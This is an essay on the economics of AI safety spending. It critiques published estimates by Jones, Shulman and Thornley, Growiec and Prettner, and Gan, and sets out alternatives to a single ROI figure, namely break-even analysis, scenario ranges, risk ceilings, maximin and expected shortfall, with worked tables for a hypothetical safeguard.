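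Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, because only their product matters. The best budget is smaller when spending is very productive or unproductive than when it is moderately productive, as in Gordon and Loeb's model of company security.

### The third of simulations that favour spending nothing

Jones then drew the inputs at random from the ranges above, 10 million times. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reported a figure slightly above 8%, with a best budget of zero in about a third of scenarios.

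The average is a poor guide for someone who doubts that safety spending works. Each run calculates the best budget as if the size of the risk and the effect of the money were already known, but a government has to choose one budget without knowing either. If it spent the average, it would waste about $2.5 trillion a year in the cases where the best budget was zero, and spend too little in the cases where the money worked well.

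The zeros matter more to such a government because they show how easily the case for spending can fail. They come from runs in which the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Spending can still be worthwhile despite a one-third chance of failure, but that chance is a good reason to start with a smaller budget and find out whether the money reduces the risk.

The 33% follows from the ranges Jones chose, and it drops to 13% if he lets the risk go as high as 10%, so it is also not an estimate of how likely safety spending is to fail.

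### Counting all ten years of the cost

The 15.8% conflicts with another of Jones's figures. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them.

The March 2025 version of the model appears to mix two units of time. Jones counts a 15.8% share as ten years of payments when he calculates how far the risk falls, but as 15.8% of a single year when he weighs the cost against the value of life, which he measures in years of consumption. Counting all ten years in the cost makes it ten times as large. The first dollar of spending then avoids only about 42 cents of expected loss, and the best budget at baseline is zero.

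Jones's results still apply to people who think the risk is higher, because a tenfold higher risk offsets a tenfold higher cost. With the full cost included, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP for someone who puts the risk at 10% over the decade, 8.3% for someone who puts it at 5%, and 1% for someone who puts it at about 2.6%. Ord's estimate of 10% over a century is only about 1% a decade, which is too low to justify any spending if spending reduces the risk as little as Jones assumes.

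Including the full cost also changes the simulation results. Spending nothing is then best in roughly 85% of combinations over the ranges in the table, and in about half if the risk can be as high as 10%.

The shorter calculation still supports spending, but at a lower rate. Its 1.8% of one year's consumption is the total for the whole decade, or 0.18% a year. For the United States, that would still be about $56 billion a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

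### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US should pay for a particular list of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters over ten years, rather than what the best budget would be. They start from Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combining these gives about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

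They claim that, in a huge number of imagined worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. This is the same 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk as in the earlier discounting example, worth $646 billion at $7 million a life and a 7% discount rate. At the package's maximum cost of $400 billion, the benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6.

They chose these inputs to be cautious. Replacing them one at a time with the values they consider more realistic raises the ratio quickly:

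| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut in risk, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5-point cut in risk | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| Also $11.8 million a life | $5.5 trillion | 13.7 |
| Also a 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

Shulman and Thornley describe the ratio in the second row as "over 5" and the last as "over 20". The larger cut in risk multiplies the ratio by five, twice as much as the other two changes combined. This input also has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley call the figure of 0.5 points their judgment and have no data on what such a package would achieve.

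The ratio is not one for AI safety. The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | $176 billion |
| A network that tests wastewater for new diseases | $122 billion |
| Enforcing the treaty against biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
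| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

AI work accounts for about 3% of the itemised cost, and nobody has estimated how much of the benefit it provides. Its own benefit-cost ratio would be about 65 if it produced the whole 0.1-point cut, or zero if it achieved nothing, in which case the package as a whole could still have a ratio of 1.6.

The historical record also supports the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the US an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. Shulman and Thornley point out that this part of their case doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. There is no similar record of AI disasters to support spending the other $10 billion on the AI measures.

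### What people would pay to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner compare two futures. In one, an AI that runs the economy reliably serves human interests, and people grow richer forever. In the other, the AI may have the wrong goals and cause human extinction. They calculate what share of consumption people in the safe future could give up every year and still be as well off as people in the risky one.

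If the danger is a one-off chance *p* of immediate extinction, their assumptions lead to a short formula for that share:

$$1 - e^{-p\,(\ln C_0 + g/\rho)}$$

Here $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, *g* is the growth rate with advanced AI, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The published figures imply that $C_0$ is about 47,000, so its logarithm is about 10.8. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, $g/\rho$ is 10. For a 10% risk, the share is $1 - e^{-2.08}$, or 87.5% of consumption.

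For much smaller risks, they conclude that people should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption a year, which for the US is about 7% of GDP. They assume a 1% chance that the AI has bad goals from the start, and a further 1% chance that it develops them later and causes extinction after 50 years. The payment ranges from 12% of consumption, with slow growth and a high discount rate, to 98%, with fast growth and a very low discount rate.

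Several assumptions push this figure up:

- The safe future lasts forever and brings growth of 5–40% a year, so extinction destroys far more than the lives people lead today.
- A value of 47,000 for $C_0$ implies that people could survive on little more than a dollar a year, which makes ordinary life look extremely valuable. If survival took $560 a year, the 87.5% would fall to about 77%.
- The calculation starts after AI has taken over. Growiec and Prettner say that the two 1% risks match Yann LeCun's low estimate, but in their own table his estimate is below 0.01%, because he doubts that a takeover will happen at all. A 0.01% chance of immediate extinction would justify paying only about 0.2% of consumption.

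They also assume that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, which they regard as cautious. If people are more risk-averse than this, extra wealth adds less to their well-being and losing everything matters more. In their preferred case, society should then build the AI only if the one-off risk is below 0.28%, whereas it would accept a risk of up to 45% with logarithmic utility.

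The main problem with using the 10% as a budget is that it is a payment for eliminating the risk entirely. Growiec and Prettner don't estimate how much a given sum would reduce the risk. People might gladly pay 10% of their consumption for complete safety, but how much they should pay for research that may not succeed is a separate question. Growiec and Prettner compare the 10% with actual spending and call the underinvestment "colossal", but that follows only if more spending would lower the risk.

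### Deciding before anyone knows what safety research achieves

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses the missing input, the productivity of safety research. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among making its systems more capable (50% at the start), making them safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger from then on.

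Gan assumes, rather than measures, how quickly safety research reduces the danger. He takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut that chance to 40%. This implies that research at the starting level of effort halves the danger about every eight months. He also assumes diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

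A regulator in the model can take computing power away from customers, up to a fixed limit on the services they lose. In the main case, the best plan with constant shares raises safety's share of computing power to 14.8% and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Using more of the safety share early lowers the chance to about 51%.

Gan then supposes that the regulator has to commit to a constant plan before learning how safety research works. He tests 13 possibilities, including low research productivity and knowledge that transfers poorly to stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the plan leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge.

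The regulator loses little here by not knowing how productive safety research is, because a plan's cost doesn't depend on that productivity. It knows in advance which plans it can afford, and the best of them is nearly the same whether safety research works well or badly. The remaining three possibilities are harder because safety research also speeds up capability. Committing to a plan without knowing about this can lose 5.9 percentage points in the main case.

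Gan's result helps a funder with a fixed budget, who can sensibly choose a plan before the science is settled, but it helps much less in deciding how large the budget should be. The same plan can leave very different levels of risk, and in one of the worst cases the chance of catastrophe is still 98%. If the company learns nothing from safety research, moving computing power to it from capability research even raises the risk in the model, because the company spends longer at each dangerous stage.

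### Objections and replies

A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post about Jones's paper asked how much risk reduction each dollar was supposed to buy. None of the calculations uses an estimate of this that is based on evidence. The reader also noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. Jones's ranges exclude this possibility because they never put the effect of spending below zero. If there were a 1 in 5 chance that Shulman and Thornley's package raised the risk by as much as they expect it to lower it, their ratio of 1.6 would fall to just under 1.

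They mainly reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because the risks often only need to exceed some low value. Their package breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, about one-thirtieth of the total. Jones likewise told Gilson that a 1% risk is enough to justify large sums. Chevalier (2025) calls Jones's central conclusion "incontrovertible", given expert forecasts, in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper.

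This reply is strong when the budget is small. At $10 billion, the AI measures in the package would break even if they lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. The reply is weaker for a budget of 1% of US GDP, which comes to $3.1 trillion over ten years. At $10 million a life and before any discounting, spending that much would break even only if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of a 1% risk. Someone who believes it would do so can accept Jones's 1% of GDP without his model, but his baseline curve implies only about a third of that reduction.

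**Diminishing returns.** Jones assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the last, but he has no data on how quickly returns fall. Whether society should spend anything at all depends on the shape of this curve. His shorter calculation uses a constant effectiveness of 0.01, which makes the first few dollars enormously productive, so the recommended spending is never zero. In his full model, the first dollars are only slightly more productive than later ones, so the recommended spending can be zero. Shulman and Thornley give a single average for the whole package, which doesn't show whether a second $400 billion would be worth spending.

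A field that spends millions has probably not yet used up its best ideas, which gives some reason to expect good returns from additional spending at first. This reasoning doesn't extend to trillions, because there may not be enough qualified researchers or promising projects to use the money.

Jones introduces his argument with the Covid pandemic, when the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But people stayed at home partly out of fear for themselves, so the 4% was not a budget that anyone chose. The 0.3% is also close to the share of Americans who died despite these sacrifices, and it doesn't measure how many deaths the sacrifices prevented. Jones concedes that there is little sense that the 4% was the right amount, but he told Gilson that the pandemic still shows how easily a society can justify large costs to save lives. That is a fair use of the comparison,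 but Covid was already killing people when Americans made those sacrifices, so it is weak evidence of what they would pay to prevent a disaster they had never seen.

**Thorstad's critique.** The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people overstate the value of reducing existential risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance *r* of extinction every century, and each century it survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is:

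$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If *r*, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk raises its value to five, a gain of one century. If *r* is 1%, the gain is still one century, from 99 to 100. Higher risk makes this century more dangerous, but it also shortens the future that people are trying to save. Preventing extinction now has astronomical value only if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there.

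In another paper, *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad criticises calculations that treat a cut in one century's risk as a permanent cut, ignore other causes of extinction, or assume that future populations will be as large as possible.

These arguments hardly weaken Jones's main result, which gives future generations no weight, or Shulman and Thornley's, which depends mostly on people alive today. They weaken Growiec and Prettner's result more, because it assumes a safe future that never ends. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that a constant risk from other causes would work like a higher discount rate. When they raise that rate from 0.2% to 1%, with 30% growth, the payment for removing the two small AI risks falls from 96% of consumption to 52%. Thorstad has also questioned the evidence for high estimates such as Ord's, and that objection applies to Shulman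 and Thornley, who build their 1.85% from Ord's figures.

Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and suggests that governments could contribute in proportion to GDP. A country that pays alone gets only part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the US alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

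### What holds across the calculations

| | Jones | Shulman and Thornley | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What share of GDP is best? | Is this package worth its cost? | What would people pay for complete safety? |
| Risk | 1% over ten years, from AI | 1.85% over ten years, from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | About 2%, once AI has taken over |
| Effect of spending | One year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk | $400 billion removes 0.1 to 0.5 points | Removes all of the risk, by assumption |
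| Value of a life | $10 million | $7 million to $11.8 million | Follows from the utility formula |
| Published result | 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years | Ratio of 1.6 to over 20 | At least 10% of consumption a year, forever |
| Main difficulty | Appears to count one year of a ten-year cost | At most $10 billion goes to AI | No link between money and risk |

In all three calculations, the stakes are high enough to justify serious spending without counting distant generations. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within a decade or two, removing that risk is worth about a year's income to the average American. A budget of a few billion dollars therefore has to reduce the risk only very slightly to be worth the money. This conclusion holds under a lower value of life, a higher discount rate and most of Thorstad's objections, but not for someone who believes that the risk is practically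 zero or that safety work does nothing.

The calculations don't support any particular share of GDP as strongly. Jones's minimum of 1% would be about $310 billion a year for AI alone, while Shulman and Thornley's list includes at most $1 billion a year for AI. The average of 8% depends on ranges that Jones chose and on how he counts the cost. The 10% of consumption is the price of a guarantee that nobody can provide.

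The calculations differ mostly in their assumptions about what a given sum would achieve, which nobody has measured for AI safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $1 billion breaks even when it lowers each American's risk of death by about 1 in 3.3 million. Jones's baseline curve implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which is too little to break even. Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption implies a reduction of about 1 in 720,000 per $1 billion spent on their mixed package, which is more than enough.

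## What can be reported instead of a single ratio

A developer that reports a 25% ROI on the $20 million safeguard has combined a known cost with a guess about how much the safeguard reduces risk. It could leave out the guess and calculate how much the safeguard would have to reduce risk to pay for itself. Economists call this break-even analysis, and it is the simplest of several alternatives to a single ratio.

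### Break-even analysis

The calculation is one division:

$$\text{break-even reduction in probability} = \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{size of the loss}}$$

A $10 billion research programme intended to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it lowers the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The analyst needs only the cost and the size of the loss, but the answer depends heavily on the size:

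| Loss | Reduction at which $10 billion pays for itself |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| $80 quadrillion (everyone alive, at $10 million each) | 1 in 8 million |

US agencies have long used this method. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now in force again, recommends it when a rule has important benefits that an agency can't quantify. The agency asks how small those benefits could be before the rule's net benefit falls to zero. The Department of Justice used the method in 2012 for its rules against sexual abuse in prisons. It estimated that the rules would cost about $470 million a year but couldn't estimate how much abuse they would prevent, so it calculated how much they would have to prevent to justify that cost.

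The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defended the method in 2014. An agency that can't estimate a benefit may still know an upper or lower limit for it, or know the value of a similar one. If the lower limit is above the break-even figure, the agency can go ahead.

Researchers have begun to apply break-even analysis to AI. In October 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. According to the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), RAND researchers have also used the method to ask whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified under a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

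The method's weakness is that someone still has to judge whether the required reduction is plausible. One easy check is that a programme can't remove more risk than exists. If the chance of the $1 trillion loss is only 0.5%, the $10 billion programme can't break even, however well it works.

The same limit applies to programmes taken together. If the chance of the loss is 5%, at most five programmes can each remove one percentage point. Yet twenty teams could each argue convincingly that their programme will remove one point, for a claimed total of 20 points from a 5% risk.

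Analysts can also compare the threshold with an expert estimate of the same effect, so that readers who distrust the experts can see which number to dispute. If each life is valued at $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion. In the biosecurity survey described earlier, experts expected that if AI had made influenza virus much easier to produce, a package of safeguards would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic at least that deadly by 0.85 percentage points. By their estimate, the package would pay for itself if it cost up to $8.5 billion a year.

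The test becomes too easy to pass when the loss is enormous. Almost any programme with a sensible plan can claim to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 million, but nobody could detect a change that small or tell it from an equally small increase. A low threshold is therefore a good reason to fund a programme only if there is independent evidence that the programme reduces the risk.

### Scenario ranges

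Break-even analysis usually treats a disaster as a single event with a single loss. AI could also do most of its damage through many accidents, each well short of a catastrophe. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), examines this possibility with four scenarios. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

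Jackson assumes that AI brings large benefits in all four scenarios and varies only the cost of accidents, misuse and social disruption. He compares the damage to fires, from small local ones to a firestorm just short of global destruction. He gives no probabilities or dollar totals, so the table adds invented numbers to show how the scenarios could inform a budget. In the table, AI's benefits are 100 a year, and a national resilience programme costs 2 a year and lowers the cost of incidents by 5%.

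| Scenario | Incidents | Yearly cost of incidents | Net benefit of AI | Saving from a 5% cut | ROI of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Mostly small and local | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | −75% |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent | 95 | 5 | 4.75 | 138% |
| Small net cost | Frequent, and spreading between industries or countries | 103 | −3 | 5.15 | 158% |
| Significant net cost | Nearly catastrophic, again and again | 200 | −100 | 10 | 400% |

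The programme loses money only in the mildest scenario. An official learns more from the whole table than from an average of its last column, because the table shows what someone has to believe to reject the programme.

Jackson uses the same 5% to argue that safety can be a competitive advantage. Suppose one country gets advanced AI five years before another, but the later country has 5% lower incident costs. With the numbers above, and ignoring the cost of resilience, the later country gains 9.75 a year in the second scenario while the leader gains 5. Its total overtakes the leader's about ten years after the leader began. In the first scenario, catching up would take about 900 years. Jackson notes that the leader's accidents could also harm the later country while it waits, delaying its recovery.

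Jackson thinks the first scenario is probably the best case. AI incidents so far have been fairly cheap and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion, which shows how far one firm's mistake can spread. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

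Many of the measures he suggests limit the size of an accident rather than its probability. For example, a company can cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so an agent that mistakenly tries to order thousands of parts gets only a few. The company can work out the largest possible loss under the cap without knowing how often agents make such mistakes.

A firm's return on these measures also depends on what other firms do. Jackson recalls that in the years after the September 11 attacks, people worried that companies would not pay to protect themselves if a careless partner could still cause them to fail. A resilience programme might therefore have a poor return for the first firm to adopt it but a good one once most others have joined.

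When scenarios support different decisions, as they do here, an analyst can add a break-even probability. If only the first two scenarios are possible, the programme loses 1.5 a year in one and gains 2.75 in the other, so it pays for itself on average if the second has at least about a 35% chance. Jackson's scenarios exclude extinction by design and don't show who within a country gains and who loses.

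The costs in each scenario also need a source. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the US government to run the insurers' pricing exercise described earlier for severe AI risks. The results could replace the invented costs in the table, at least for incidents that resemble something insurers know.

### Risk ceilings

A regulator can also decide how much risk is acceptable and then look for the cheapest way to stay below that level. Suppose the yearly chance of the $50 billion failure is 1 in 1,000 and the developer can choose one of three versions of the safeguard:

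| Version | Yearly cost | Remaining yearly risk | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $5 million | 1 in 1,250 | 100% |
| Standard | $20 million | 1 in 2,000 | 25% |
| Strict | $90 million | 1 in 10,000 | −50% |

With a risk ceiling of 1 in 2,000, the developer buys the standard version, although the basic one has a higher ROI. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, it has to buy the strict one. Setting a ceiling doesn't require an estimate of what the failure would cost, but it implies one. Moving from standard to strict costs another $70 million and lowers the risk by another 4 in 10,000, which is worth the money only if the failure would cost at least $175 billion.

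A report can compare the estimated risk with a stated threshold, as nuclear regulators do. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a power plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. It also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core. British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

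Engineers estimate a reactor's risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and can compare the result with experience. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five cores. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the US benchmark, although four of the five reactors were outside the United States. Neither the calculation nor the comparison is available for the worst AI failures.

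Proposed ceilings for AI are also far looser than those for nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that each leading company should cause no more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company that stayed at this ceiling for a year would cause a risk of about 11%, which is more than 1,000 times the US benchmark for reactor core damage, a far less severe accident.

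*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) tests whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's 75% chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows no stage of development to be more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up.

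The final AI model is the most dangerous, so safety research has to have achieved enough by the time it arrives. Let *h* be the monthly danger of running that model with no safety knowledge at all, and *c* the ceiling. The amount of safety knowledge *S* has to satisfy:

$$h\,e^{-S} \le c \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \ge \ln\frac{h}{c}$$

In Gan's scenario, *h* is 2.82 a month and *c* is 0.0492 a month, for all companies together. These are rates, so they can exceed 1. At a rate of 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would happen after about 11 days on average. Safety research therefore has to cut the danger by a factor of about 57, which is nearly six halvings. If all computing power is devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, so it can keep both promises in principle. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive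 as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both.

Gan then looks for a plan that works, and finds one in which the developer spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this plan, the developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

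At that level of productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a cheaper version needs only 7.5 months of learning, and customers lose 4.1%. Gan reports the risk and the loss to customers separately, so a reader can weigh them without accepting anyone's price for a human life.

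A monthly ceiling can still allow a high total risk, because monthly risks add up. A developer that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than if it went at full speed. Gan's plan is much safer because the monthly risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time and reaches it only at the end. A regulator should therefore limit the total risk over the period as well as the risk in any month.

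A ceiling on danger also depends on what safety spending achieves. If safety research could be arbitrarily unproductive, a regulator couldn't guarantee any ceiling below the final model's unprotected danger. When research is weak, an enforced ceiling delays the technology, whereas a fixed budget leaves the world in more danger. Gan's companion model, discussed in the previous section, works like a fixed budget. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 25% instead of 75%, using customers' computing power for early safety research lowers that chance to 14%.

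Who chooses the ceiling matters as much as how a developer meets it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They say both use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards than those society already requires for nuclear and military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in such systems to meet the established standards.

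Gan's ceiling illustrates Khlaaf and West's concern. Gan sets it at the level that uses up the 12 months of delay that the rival allows, so it reflects how long a developer can delay rather than what people would accept. Khlaaf and West are right that a ceiling needs public approval, especially when the people at risk have no part in the decision. But a regulator that adopted nuclear standards for AI would still need a way to determine whether a model meets them.

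### Maximin and precaution

All of these methods use probabilities somewhere. The maximin rule is designed for Knightian uncertainty, in which no probabilities are available. A decision-maker who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose a developer can buy the $20 million safeguard, pay $1 billion a year for a containment system that limits the damage from any failure to $1 billion, or do nothing.

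| Option | Result if nothing goes wrong | Result if the failure happens |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | −$50 billion |
| Buy the safeguard | −$20 million | −$50.02 billion |
| Buy the containment system | −$1 billion | −$2 billion |

Under maximin, the containment system is the best option at any price below $49 billion a year. The $20 million safeguard ranks below doing nothing. It makes the failure less likely but still possible, so its worst case is the same disaster plus the cost of the safeguard. Most AI safety work also lowers a probability without reducing it to zero, so it has no value under a strict maximin rule.

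Sunstein argued in 2020 that maximin is usually a bad rule for regulators because following it would tend to make people worse off. For example, if the chance of failure is really 1 in 1,000, the containment system avoids $49 million a year in expected losses but costs $1 billion, an ROI of −95%.

Sunstein still found maximin attractive in some cases. If the worst outcome is fairly likely, or so terrible that its expected cost is high even at a low probability, maximin and cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice. Maximin adds something to that analysis when losses are heavy-tailed or when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein warned against using it when removing the danger would be very expensive or would mean giving up a chance of enormous gains.

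The philosopher John Rawls set similar limits in 1971. He thought maximin made sense when people can't judge the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. Advanced AI may well meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because many people care a great deal about what AI might add to their lives, such as cures for diseases.

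Sunstein makes a related objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which tell regulators to prevent a possible harm before anyone has proved it. Regulation can cause harm too, so a principle that forbids every possible harm also forbids regulation. For example, delaying an AI system that finds cancers earlier could cost lives. This is a good objection to a blanket rule, but it has less force when one option risks extinction and the other risks a delay of a few years, because people can recover from a delay.

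The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed a compromise in 2011, based on economists' models of decisions without reliable probabilities. A decision maker considers both the worst and the best case and gives the worst case a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha \times \text{worst case} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best case}$$

Maximin is the special case in which $\alpha$ is 1. The formula is more useful when the cases are not single outcomes but expected costs under different estimates of the risk. Suppose estimates of the yearly risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the $20 million safeguard halves whatever the risk is:

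| | Expected yearly cost if the risk is 1 in 10,000 | Expected yearly cost if the risk is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | $5 million | $500 million |
| With the safeguard | $22.5 million | $270 million |

The safeguard now does better in the worst case, so even a strict maximin rule would choose it. With Farber's formula, the developer should buy it if $\alpha$ exceeds about 7%. Someone who rejects it must be almost certain that the low estimate is right or care very little about being wrong.

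This example also supports the argument for quantified analysis over precaution, because the rule worked well when given a range of probabilities and poorly when it used only the worst outcome. But the range is a judgement, and a decision maker who widens it to include a yearly risk of 1 in 10 can justify spending ten times as much. Farber's formula also ignores every estimate between the two ends of the range, and there is no agreed way to choose $\alpha$.

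### Expected shortfall

Banks and insurers use expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. It focuses on bad outcomes without relying entirely on the very worst one. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chose it to replace value at risk, an older measure of trading risk that gives only the point at which the worst cases begin, not how bad they get.

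Suppose a developer's yearly losses look like this:

| Loss in a year | Probability |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% |
| $10 million | 9% |
| $100 million | 0.9% |
| $50 billion | 0.1% |

The average loss is $52.7 million a year. The worst 1% of years consists of the bottom two rows, so its expected shortfall is:

$$\frac{0.9\% \times \$100\text{ million} + 0.1\% \times \$50\text{ billion}}{1\%} = \$5.09 \text{ billion}$$

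Value at risk at the same 99% level is only $10 million, because losses stay at or below that amount in 99% of years. A developer that reported this figure would leave out the disaster.

Now suppose that the $20 million safeguard halves the chance of the $50 billion loss, and that the years it saves have a $1 million loss instead. Its measured effect depends on how much of the tail the developer reports:

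| Share of years averaged | Expected shortfall without the safeguard | Expected shortfall with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | $1.03 billion | $0.53 billion |
| Worst 1% | $5.09 billion | $2.59 billion |
| Worst 0.1% | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Worst 0.05% | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The safeguard appears useless in the last row for the same reason that it was rejected under maximin. A developer should therefore report expected shortfall at more than one level, and choose the levels before seeing which ones make its safeguard look good.

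Expected shortfall still depends on estimates of the rarest losses, even when nobody has data on them. If the chance of the $50 billion loss is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, expected shortfall for the worst 1% of years falls from $5.09 billion to about $590 million. If the developer leaves out the $50 billion row because no such failure has happened, it falls to $91 million. A bank can compare its estimates with hundreds of trading days a year, but a developer that measures yearly losses would wait a century, on average, for one year from the worst 1%.

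A heavy tail makes this worse. If the largest losses follow a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall equals value at risk multiplied by $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is now the tail exponent. The multiplier is 3 for an exponent of 1.5 and 11 for 1.1. If the exponent is 1 or less, expected shortfall and the average loss are both infinite. Expected shortfall is most useful for risks such as fraud or service failures, where a company has records of enough bad years to estimate how large the losses in those years are.

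### A disclosure for the $20 million safeguard

A developer could combine several of these methods on a single page. The table below does this for the original safeguard, assuming the developer is worth $10 billion.

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million a year |
| Frequent losses avoided | None claimed |
| Catastrophic loss considered | A failure that does $50 billion of damage |
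| Yearly chance without the safeguard | 1 in 1,000, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Effect of the safeguard | Halves the chance; this is a judgement and nobody has measured it |
| Expected loss avoided | $25 million a year, with a range from $2.5 million to $250 million |
| Net benefit | $5 million a year, with a range from −$17.5 million to $230 million |
| Break-even reduction | 1 in 2,500 a year |
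| Most likely result | The safeguard averts nothing (99.95% of years) |
| Whose losses are counted | Everyone's; counting only the developer's own losses, the ROI is −75% |
| Left unpriced | Failures larger than $50 billion, harm to national security or democracy, and delays to new products |

The developer separates frequent losses from catastrophic ones because the evidence for them is so different. If the safeguard also prevented everyday failures, the developer could use its own records to estimate the saving. A saving of $8 million a year would leave $12 million to be covered by the benefit of reducing catastrophic risk, and the break-even reduction would fall to about 1 in 4,200. Readers could then see how much of the case rests on records rather than judgement.

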